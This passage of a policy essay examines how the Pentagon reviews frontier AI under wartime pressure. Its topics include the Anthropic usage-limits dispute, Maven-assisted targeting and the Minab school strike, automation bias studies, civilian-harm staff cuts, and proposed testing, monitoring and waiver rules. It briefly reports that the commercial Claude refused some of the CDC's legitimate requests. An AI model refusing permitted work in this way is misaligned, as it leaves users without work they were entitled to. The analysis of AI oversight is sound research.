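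Agencies may grant temporary exceptions, including for testing and for sharing intelligence about threats. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the NSA has one for Anthropic. In April, news outlets had reported that the NSA was starting to use Mythos, a model Anthropic was offering for cyber defence. The memorandum does not distinguish between a company that objects on principle and one that warns its model will fail at a task, so both could lose their contracts.

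### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The best argument for supplier limits is that the supplier has seen its model fail. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Manufacturers often set such limits, such as the maximum load for an aircraft. Another advantage is that the Barrier Removal Board can waive most Pentagon rules on AI but not a supplier's limit.

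Anthropic knew more about Claude than about war. Whether an autonomous weapon works also depends on its sensors, its targets and what the enemy does, and the military knows more about those than Anthropic does. A ban on surveillance is also a judgement about purpose, unlike an aircraft's maximum load, which applies whatever the flight is for.

Hegseth's main objection was that "unelected tech executives" should not decide what the armed forces may do. This objection is strong against the surveillance ban, which rests partly on Anthropic's view that the law is out of date. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who misjudges whether the law is adequate, but they cannot remove Amodei. The objection is weaker when a company declines to sell a product for a job the product does badly. Anthropic also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

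A company's terms can change, too. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions in the talks, and it told the court that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A company under that pressure might relax a limit that its own tests still supported, and a new owner or chief executive might add one unrelated to safety.

The Pentagon's practical worry was that Anthropic's AI might be unavailable when needed. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the military would need to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. That would be unworkable with a missile in the air. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving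 control over lawful military uses.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon's version has no safeguard that steps in during use, so a contractual limit would not have made it stop working in the middle of an operation. But a model can still refuse a request because of how its maker trained it, and officers need to know what it might refuse before they rely on it.

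### What other suppliers accepted

Elon Musk's xAI agreed to "all lawful uses" on classified systems four days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the government's move against Claude, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

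OpenAI amended its agreement with the Pentagon after protests from users and employees. The agreement now forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and requires a separate contract change before intelligence agencies can use the models, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Pushes Out Anthropic as OpenAI Narrows Its Deal After Backlash*. The Pentagon thus accepted a written limit on surveillance soon after banning Anthropic, which had insisted on one.

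The two limits may differ in scope. One of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more information about Americans "than the user intended". A ban on intentional surveillance would not obviously cover that.

The full terms for most of the eight companies on the classified networks do not appear to be public. But when one supplier refuses a use, the Pentagon can turn to another, as Hegseth told Amodei in February. A supplier's limit can therefore prevent a use only if every capable supplier imposes it. Punishing Anthropic makes that less likely. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. Companies that fear it may also say less about their models' faults, which testers need to know about.

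### Permission is different from performance

Suppliers' usage limits could not replace a safety review even if every supplier kept them, because they restrict what a model may be used for without testing whether it works. Suppose Claude ran the target-ranking tool described at the start, with an officer approving each strike. The tool would comply with Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare even if it regularly ranked farm trucks above missile launchers. Anthropic's terms also allowed intelligence analysis, where errors can be just as deadly, but set no standard of accuracy.

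An "any lawful use" clause gives the Pentagon permission to use a model but, like a supplier's own limits, no evidence that the model is safe. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so a supplier that accepts every lawful use may be selling a model that is just as hard to inspect.

A supplier also cannot check whether the military is keeping to the supplier's limits. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a news report.

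The two bans also raise different kinds of questions. Testers could examine whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, and a better model might one day pass. But Congress and the courts have to decide how much the government should be allowed to learn about its citizens from data it can legally buy, because no test can settle that.

According to Anthropic, the Pentagon and its cloud providers ran security tests and independent evaluations before the Pentagon approved a new version of Claude. In the evaluations, they gave the model prompts resembling real work and compared its answers with those of people and other models. The government did not dispute this account in court. It suggests more independent testing than Kane and Chaudhry's criticism of the Pentagon's reliance on suppliers' benchmarks would imply. The results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the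 tests covered anything as dangerous as choosing a target.

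## What does AI-assisted targeting in war show about weakened review?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. American commanders still used Claude that day, as part of a targeting system called Maven. They struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one American strike hit a primary school. Testing before deployment can show how well such a system works in general, but during a war someone also has to check each target.

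### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that AI could search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on it but withdrew after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. Palantir's software, the Maven Smart System, closely resembles the imaginary target-ranking tool described at the start. All the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, now use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

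CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe how it works:

1. Maven collects data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in pictures, mark possible targets on a screen. Analysts can confirm or correct the labels.
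3. The software lists targets of a chosen kind, such as radar stations, and ranks them by importance.
4. An officer picks a target, compares the aircraft and weapons that could reach it, and decides whether to strike.
5. The officer sends the order from the same screen. Maven then takes in reports of the damage and produces a new list.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. This is a good argument for Maven, because software that gathers the data could give people much more time to check each target. But commanders can also use the saved time to strike more targets.

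A language model mostly helps between detection and decision, where it can summarize documents, answer an officer's questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the project, explains that language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets in images.

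Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets", while Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets. Both accounts could be right if Claude mainly sorted targets that people or other software had already found.

Software that only ranks targets may not need a legal weapons review. But General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, agreed that Maven was a weapons system, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

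### How accurate are the detections?

Pentagon leaders wanted Maven in use by the end of 2017, about eight months after approving it. The team deployed it in Somalia by the deadline, but the special operators there found it useless and disconnected it. It later helped them spot people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong.

Models that were right 70% of the time in Afghanistan were right only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, Air Force Times reported.

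These figures are old, and engineers have had years to retrain the models, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer results. MeriTalk reported that the intelligence agency responsible for Maven's imagery models had accredited two models under formal criteria, one of them from Maven, but its report gives no accuracy scores.

A correct detection can still lead to a wrongful strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, but the detection did not establish who was in it. A commander called in an attack, which killed two men and left a third, Barakat, without his right arm. Barakat said they were farm workers driving home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

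### How long does a reviewer have?

American forces struck 13,000 targets in the war's first 38 days, about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets*.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the normal checks, based on accounts from former officers. Central Command keeps a list of fixed sites, which military lawyers examine. In the day or two before a strike, reviewers confirm that each target is legitimate, and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images if something looks odd. A senior officer must approve each addition to the strike list, according to Harici. The Pentagon has not published a record of which checks each target in Iran received.

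The time available is easier to estimate. Suppose *n* reviewers are on duty at every hour of the day, and *k* of them must check each target separately. A day has 1,440 minutes, so with 1,000 targets each check can take

1,440 × *n* / (1,000 × *k*) minutes.

| Reviewers on duty at any time | Minutes per check, one check per target | Minutes per check, three checks per target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
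| 20 | 28.8 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 144 | 48 |

One officer approving all 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Kane and Chaudhry cite Manson's book for a rate of 5,000 targets in a day, which would leave that officer 17 seconds for each.

Nobody outside the military knows how many people reviewed targets in Iran. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 cell with more than 2,000. Some news reports have applied the figure of 20 to Iran, but it comes from those exercises.

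The averages are also rough because analysts chose many fixed targets long before the war and could have checked them then. Targets that appeared during the fighting were probably checked much more quickly.

### Do people defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem the machine did not flag. One officer described approving Maven's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That could be automation bias, or the suggestions could have been right.

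In two experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how a robot's opinions influence people's decisions about whether to fire. Participants briefly saw pictures labeled as enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its label, identified it as an enemy or civilian, and heard the robot's opinion before making a final choice about whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random. When its opinion differed from theirs, participants changed their identification in about 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second, which made them much less accurate.

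The participants were not trained officers, and they saw each picture for less than a second, so the experiments are better evidence about people who are unsure and rushed than about an analyst who has half an hour to study a satellite image.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment, also published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, some advised by an AI system and others by a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short introduction to a tool like Maven could make an officer trust it too much.

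### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that researchers identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults. Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between it and the base, three public entrances opened, and workers painted a sports field on the asphalt. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled it military, and officers at Central Command reportedly took its coordinates from those records without checking current images, according to Just Security. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible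 precautions, which the law of war requires.

CNN's anonymous sources said senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If the sources are right, this directly links hurry and a skipped check to civilian deaths.

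*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarizes a longer account that Bloomberg published in September. An analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation also blamed over-reliance on AI. Staff had used Maven to do hours of work in minutes, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

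Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature to Maven that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers missed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

### Was AI to blame?

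The newsletter's headline makes a stronger claim than its text, which lists AI as one of several causes. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target list. However, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Maven could have done so just by repeating the old database entry.

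Public evidence does not show whether Maven's computer vision ever analyzed the building, whether Claude summarized anything about it, or whether staff using older tools would have caught the mistake. American forces have made similar errors without Maven. A 2021 strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after the military misidentified its target.

The evidence that people skipped verification is much stronger than the evidence that AI malfunctioned. Automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine, may explain why staff expected Maven to find the problem, but commanders who overrode automated warnings did the opposite. Better use of software might have saved the school. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review.

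The review after the strike has also stalled. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, according to members of Congress. By early July nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for its usual detailed review. CNN's sources said Central Command had also restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid more mistakes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the agency's review, and that the delay came from a need to examine failures going back years.

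In July 2026, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the strike on a school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. A UN mission has meanwhile found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

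### The offices that worked to reduce civilian harm

In 2022, after many civilians had died in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce such deaths. About 200 people worked on it. According to ProPublica, they were meant to map where civilians were before an attack, and reports of harm afterwards would prompt an investigation. Some of them also challenged proposed strikes.

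Hegseth considered civilian-protection work "woke" and asked commanders in early 2025 how far to cut it, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The mildest of his three options would have removed 65% of the staff. Nine commanders chose that option, and two others rejected all three and asked to keep the full programme. Central Command warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

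By the start of the Iran war, about two dozen people remained, some of them part-time. Central Command's team had shrunk from 16 people to one, though Bloomberg gave its earlier size as ten. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which handled training and research, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian harm and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

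Hegseth mainly argued that the programme got in the way of lethality, so these cuts are a weaker example of using urgency to justify less review than his cuts to weapons testing. The legal result was similar, though. Congress requires the Pentagon to have both a policy on civilian casualties and the center, but neither requirement kept the staff in place.

The DoD Inspector General (2026) warned in May that the department might no longer be complying with its own policy. Slow hiring and weak oversight had already hampered the plan before Hegseth took office, but by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of its 11 objectives. Work then stalled or went backwards. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, rejected the inspector general's call for a plan to ensure compliance, though in April he had proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. The Pentagon does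 not appear to have announced a decision.

Nobody can say whether a full team would have saved the school. If all 16 people at Central Command had worked 12-hour shifts on the first day, they would have had about 11 and a half minutes for each of 1,000 targets, compared with 43 seconds for the one person who was left. A larger team would have been most useful in the weeks before the war, when it could have checked the target list for sites near schools and hospitals.

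### Israel after October 2023

The Israeli military reportedly loosened its rules for approving strikes in Gaza. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day Hamas attacked Israel, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. The newspaper found that the military began tightening some of the rules in November 2023.

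The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said its forces had consistently used lawful methods. It also argued that the conditions were unprecedented, with Hamas fighting from among civilians.

A former Israeli military chief said one AI system could generate about 100 targets a day, according to Tech Brew, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts by anonymous intelligence officers of another system, Lavender, which had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

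The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the reports are accurate, Israeli officers knowingly accepted more civilian deaths per strike. No public evidence shows that any American officer knew the building in Minab was a school. A slower review would probably have helped more in Minab, because Israeli officers who followed the new rules could have approved many of the same strikes even after a careful check.

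### Has Maven increased civilian deaths?

The best available figures come from Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) compares the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79.

Much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. That change could explain the rise even if AI had no effect. The early software was also so poor that operators disconnected it for a time.

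A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not. According to Airwars, the US military has said it cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning, so even the military's own investigators may be unable to make that comparison.

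## What review of frontier AI could last under pressure?

Legislators, researchers and officials have proposed several ways to keep checking military AI when leaders are in a hurry. Most resemble something governments have already tried, so past results give some idea of which would last.

### Writing review into law

Congress sets policy for the Pentagon each year through the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 act 18 to 9 in June 2026, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. According to the Arms Control Association, that version's rules on military AI came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

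Section 1647, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law and extend it to AI that helps people choose targets.

| Subject | What the Senate text requires | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | It sets no minimum time or standard for checking a target |
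| Intervention | Operators can stop a weapon at any stage | Only as far as practicable, and "when appropriate given system design" |
| Target selection | The system keeps records of the data, its logic and what operators did | Only as far as practicable |
| Testing | DOT&E makes sure that realistic tests take place, whichever buying route the programme uses | The Director can appoint somebody else to do this |
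| Incidents | The Pentagon keeps a central store of reports on failures and near misses | The Pentagon does not have to publish them |
| Nuclear weapons | AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate one | AI may still help with warning and targeting |

The US military has said it cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. If records of target selection were kept, investigators of a strike like the one on the school in Minab could look up what the software recommended and what the operator did next.

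The committee wants the Pentagon to copy aviation, where pilots report near misses so that others can learn from them. The incident reports would include cases in which AI chose a wrong target but nobody fired. Operators could also report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal.

The section's scope is less clear. It applies to AI that helps confirm a target or decide whether to attack it, which should include the imaginary target-ranking tool. But the exceptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and software that only ranks targets is arguably not a weapon. The section does not cover models used for logistics or office work.

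The section would also reduce the number of officials who must agree. The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and three before fielding. The Senate text would have one official verify it at each stage, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That official would be the under secretary for research and engineering, whom Hegseth told to set up the Barrier Removal Board, or someone else the Secretary picks.

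The section's biggest weakness may be a clause near the end, which states that nothing in the section prevents the "rapid development and deployment" of AI in a national security crisis, a conflict or a war. Officials could cite this clause whenever they claim urgency, even though it is not a formal waiver. If the section had been law in February 2026, the Pentagon could have cited the clause on the first day of the war with Iran.

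DOT&E's statute protected its powers but not its staff. The Senate text would give the office many more systems to test, while the Pentagon is asking to cut its budget by two-thirds. The Director would then probably have to hand much of the testing to the military services. Setting a minimum staff level in law would protect the office better than adding another general duty.

Opponents of a detailed law worry that it will go out of date and slow the Pentagon down. They can point to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and criticizes the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) suggests letting the rules expire after one or two years unless Congress renews them. Renewal helped with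 the cargo scanner and Secure Flight because legislators had to look at the evidence every year. But expiry lets a review disappear if Congress is distracted or deadlocked.

A more serious objection is that the section requires an annual report to Congress but sets no consequence for fielding a system without verification. Congress could add one by withholding money for any AI system that lacks a completed test, as it did for the scanner. The Senate bill already uses a mild form of this pressure by restricting some officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

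### The House text and the state of the bill

The House Armed Services Committee took a lighter approach. Its text gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with the 90 days in Trump's June memorandum. The new policy would have to keep commanders responsible for the use of force and include a way to identify who authorized, supervised or could stop each use. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the committee also wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection.

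The House approach would be easier to adapt to new technology, but the details would stay in a directive that a later secretary could rewrite. Neither committee settled what should happen to the directive's waiver for urgent military needs. Basumallik and colleagues compared the two texts and found it unclear whether the waiver would remain in force under the Senate version.

The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). A Senate vote to begin debate failed that month, with 50 in favour and 46 against when 60 votes were needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Congress does not appear to have passed a final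 act by early December 2026, so the Senate bill's rules on AI could still change or disappear.

### How can testers keep up with new models?

Under the Senate text, a verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". That makes sense for a missile, but if a company releases a new AI model every three months and officials treat each one as a variant, 12 models could rely on a single verification. DOT&E could order new tests after a change, but only if it noticed the change and had staff available.

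The 2026 act is also slow, giving the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. By then, companies will probably have replaced the models in use today several times. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people use it in a year, which could leave out a specialized targeting tool with a few dozen users.

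A faster method would start with a standing set of realistic test tasks for each job, with answers that experts have agreed on. When a new model arrives, testers would give the same tasks to the old and new models and compare the results.

Suppose the old model gets 50 of 1,000 tasks wrong. The new one corrects 35 of those mistakes but makes 25 new ones, for a total of 40. This is weak evidence that the new model is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The 25 new mistakes also matter because staff may have learned to watch for the old ones.

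A perfect score can also mislead. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent tasks, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 correct answers, the rate could still be as high as 1%. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, and a 1% error rate at that scale would mean about 10 errors.

The main objection to standing test sets is that they take a lot of experts' time. If each task takes an hour to write and check, a set of 1,000 would take one person about six months. But the Pentagon could use the same set for all eight companies on its classified networks and for every later model. The House Armed Services Committee has also considered a shared list of test facilities and new regional test centres, which could reduce the cost of larger trials.

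The test sets would have to stay secret from suppliers. DHS let companies practise on almost the same radioactive sources that it later used to test their cargo scanners, which made the results much less useful. But suppliers that cannot see the tasks will find it harder to fix the faults, so testers could share a few examples of each fault and then replace those examples in the test set with new ones.

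### Staged release and going back

Some faults appear only when ordinary people use a model for real work, so the next step is to release it to a small group. GenAI.mil is open to more than 3 million people. If 1% of them, or 30,000 people, each gave a new model five tasks a day, a fault that affects one task in 10,000 would appear about 15 times a day. Even if users noticed and reported only one case in 20, testers would receive about five reports a week.

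The same method works badly for targeting. A cell of 20 officers might give the tool 1,000 tasks a day. At the same rates, testers would wait about 200 days for one report, and the fault could have killed someone by then. It would be safer to run the new model in the background on the same data while officers keep using the old one. Analysts could then study the cases where the two models disagree.

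Monitoring has to continue after the full release. Each week, an expert could check a random sample of answers, with a record of which model produced each one. The Senate bill would make this easier by requiring AI tools to cite sources for what they write, although a model can cite a source that does not support its claim. The bill would also require standards for evaluating AI agents before and after deployment.

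For GenAI.mil, however, the Senate committee mostly wants to measure use. The bill would require the Pentagon to brief Congress on the number of users, the length of their prompts, how often they come back and similar measures. The list does not include how often the answers are wrong. Congress could add an error rate for each main kind of task.

If monitoring reveals a serious fault, staff must be able to return to the earlier model. The supplier must keep that model available, and the Pentagon must keep the model's security approval current. Staff should practise switching back, since other software may have come to depend on the new model. Sometimes the earlier model will be unsafe too, for example because attackers have found a way to manipulate it. A sudden ban on a supplier, like the one on Anthropic, also prevents staff from returning to that supplier's earlier models.

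The timetable below illustrates how much of this could fit into the 30 days Hegseth's strategy allows between a model's public release and its deployment.

| Days after public release | What staff do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Install the model on an isolated network and record its exact version | Whether it runs, and whether known attacks work |
| 4–8 | Give the standing test sets to the old and new models | Which tasks the new model does worse |
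| 9–14 | Study the disagreements, and try to mislead the model | Why it fails, and how easily an enemy could make it fail |
| 15–25 | Let 1% of office users try it, and run it in the background for targeting | Which faults are common in real work |
| 26–28 | Practise returning to the old model | Whether they could undo the release |
| 29–30 | A named official decides on each job separately | Whether to release, restrict or refuse it |

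Several important tests would not fit:

- An operational test, with tired staff and an opponent who adapts, takes months to plan and run.
- A study of whether officers check the answers less carefully as they come to trust the model needs many weeks of use.
- A search for very rare faults needs too many tasks. To show that a fault affects fewer than one task in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 correct answers in a row.
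- A new legal review may take longer than a month if the model will do a job that lawyers have not considered before.

A model could therefore be ready for most office work within 30 days, while officers kept using the old model to choose targets until the longer tests finished. This would fit the strategy, which does not require every office to use each new model. If military testers had early access, some of the longer tests could start sooner.

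The timetable would need more testers than the Pentagon has. Its Responsible AI Division is already short of staff, and if eight companies each released four models a year, two or three 30-day tests would be running at any time.

Waiting can also do harm. A new model may correct a dangerous mistake that the old one keeps making, and a comparison on the test set could reveal this within about a week. Officials would then have a good reason to skip the remaining tests and would need a proper way to do so.

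### Waivers that leave a record

Congress has already made one kind of waiver more visible. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified, but can have a classified annex. An earlier act requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, including those with waivers.

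Basumallik and colleagues found a gap in the newer rule. If the Pentagon estimates that a waiver will last six months and then keeps it for three years, it does not have to send another notice. They recommend requiring a new notice for each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date. The rule also covers only this directive, so the Barrier Removal Board can waive other AI tests without telling Congress.

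Past waivers show why the end date matters. The Pentagon kept buying the Army's handheld biometric device for years after the urgent need that had justified exempting it from technical standards. But an end date is not enough if renewal becomes routine, as it did with President Bush's surveillance programme, which officials kept renewing with memos about the terrorist threat. A request to extend an AI waiver should therefore include evidence about how well the system works as well as evidence about the threat.

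Under a stronger waiver, commanders could put a new model into the target-ranking tool before its operational test only if the Deputy Secretary signed a short document. It would name the missing test, explain what the new model would do better than the old one, and limit the new model's use to one headquarters. Congress would receive a copy within 30 days. The waiver would end after 90 days, and officers would return to the old model unless independent testers had finished a trial and reported that the new one was good enough.

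The automatic return is the most important part. DOT&E reported its critical findings on the Predator after the Air Force had received most of the aircraft, so the test changed little. If a system can't stay in use without a good test result, the officials who want it have a reason to get it tested.

Officials could probably write a short document when a test is missing, though they would object that even this takes time. Trump's June memorandum already requires a similar written report when an agency keeps a supplier that it would otherwise have to drop.

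The need for secrecy is a stronger objection, because an enemy could use a public list of untested systems to look for weaknesses. The Pentagon could give Congress the details in secret, as it does for sensitive cyber operations, and publish only the number of waivers and how many have expired.

Officials who skipped a test without issuing a waiver would still be hard to catch. By August, the Pentagon had missed several other deadlines in the 2026 act. An inspector general could sample the AI systems in use and check that each had a test result or a current waiver. This would work even if nobody reported a problem, but the inspector general would need enough staff and access.

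### Britain's named officers

Britain's main rules for military AI are in a policy document called JSP 936, the first part of which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. In response, each of the ministry's main organizations named a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer must make sure the organization has the right processes for applying the ministry's ethical principles and escalating difficult cases, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the officers' first report.

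The report's main finding was that the basic structure existed. Every major organization had appointed an officer, as the UK Defence Journal noted. The ministry described this as "the start of a journey" towards making AI a normal part of its work. Its published summary does not give the number of AI systems the officers had delayed, changed or rejected, so it is weak evidence that this structure can stop a bad AI system.

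In December 2025, the Ministry of Defence's ethics advisory panel suggested publishing case studies to show how many people help develop and use AI, and who besides senior officers makes decisions (*Minutes of 11th EAP meeting*, 2025). The panel also wanted the ministry to explain the limits of AI products as well as their benefits.

Britain's named officers are useful because everyone knows whom to ask when something goes wrong, whereas Trump's memorandum does not name anyone to test a particular model before soldiers use it. But the British officers work for the organizations that want the AI. Privacy officers at ICE and CBP were in a similar position when they accepted old paperwork for a new face-recognition app.

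JSP 936 is also a policy, so ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament. The usual reply is that a policy is easier to update, and that good checks help people adopt AI faster. Imperial College London makes the second argument in a briefing paper on AI in British defence, policing and national security, but also finds that the supply of such checks and demand for them are limited. Organizations that do not ask for checks when they have time are unlikely to insist on them in an emergency.

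The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does little to fill this gap because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. European governments argued that national security is their own responsibility and that international law already covers the conduct of war. A company that also sells a model to civilians in the EU has to follow the act's rules for those sales. Some of the resulting safety documents could help a defence ministry, but they would not show whether the model can choose targets.

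### Can an agreement between rivals reduce the pressure?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

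Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Bessent did not say what makes an operation "major" or what a person has to do to be "involved". American officers approved the targets in Iran, so the strike on the school in Minab would have satisfied the agreement as he described it. An officer who approved 1,000 targets in a day, with 86 seconds for each, would also have satisfied it.

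The understanding also leaves the main source of pressure in place. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the understanding, but he also said American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He described no limit on how fast either country can field AI and no requirement that either test it first.

It could still weaken one argument for haste. In June, Trump wrote that America's competitors were using AI with little regard for human oversight. An official who now wants to justify removing people from a decision by saying that China has done so would have to explain why Xi agreed to keep them involved.

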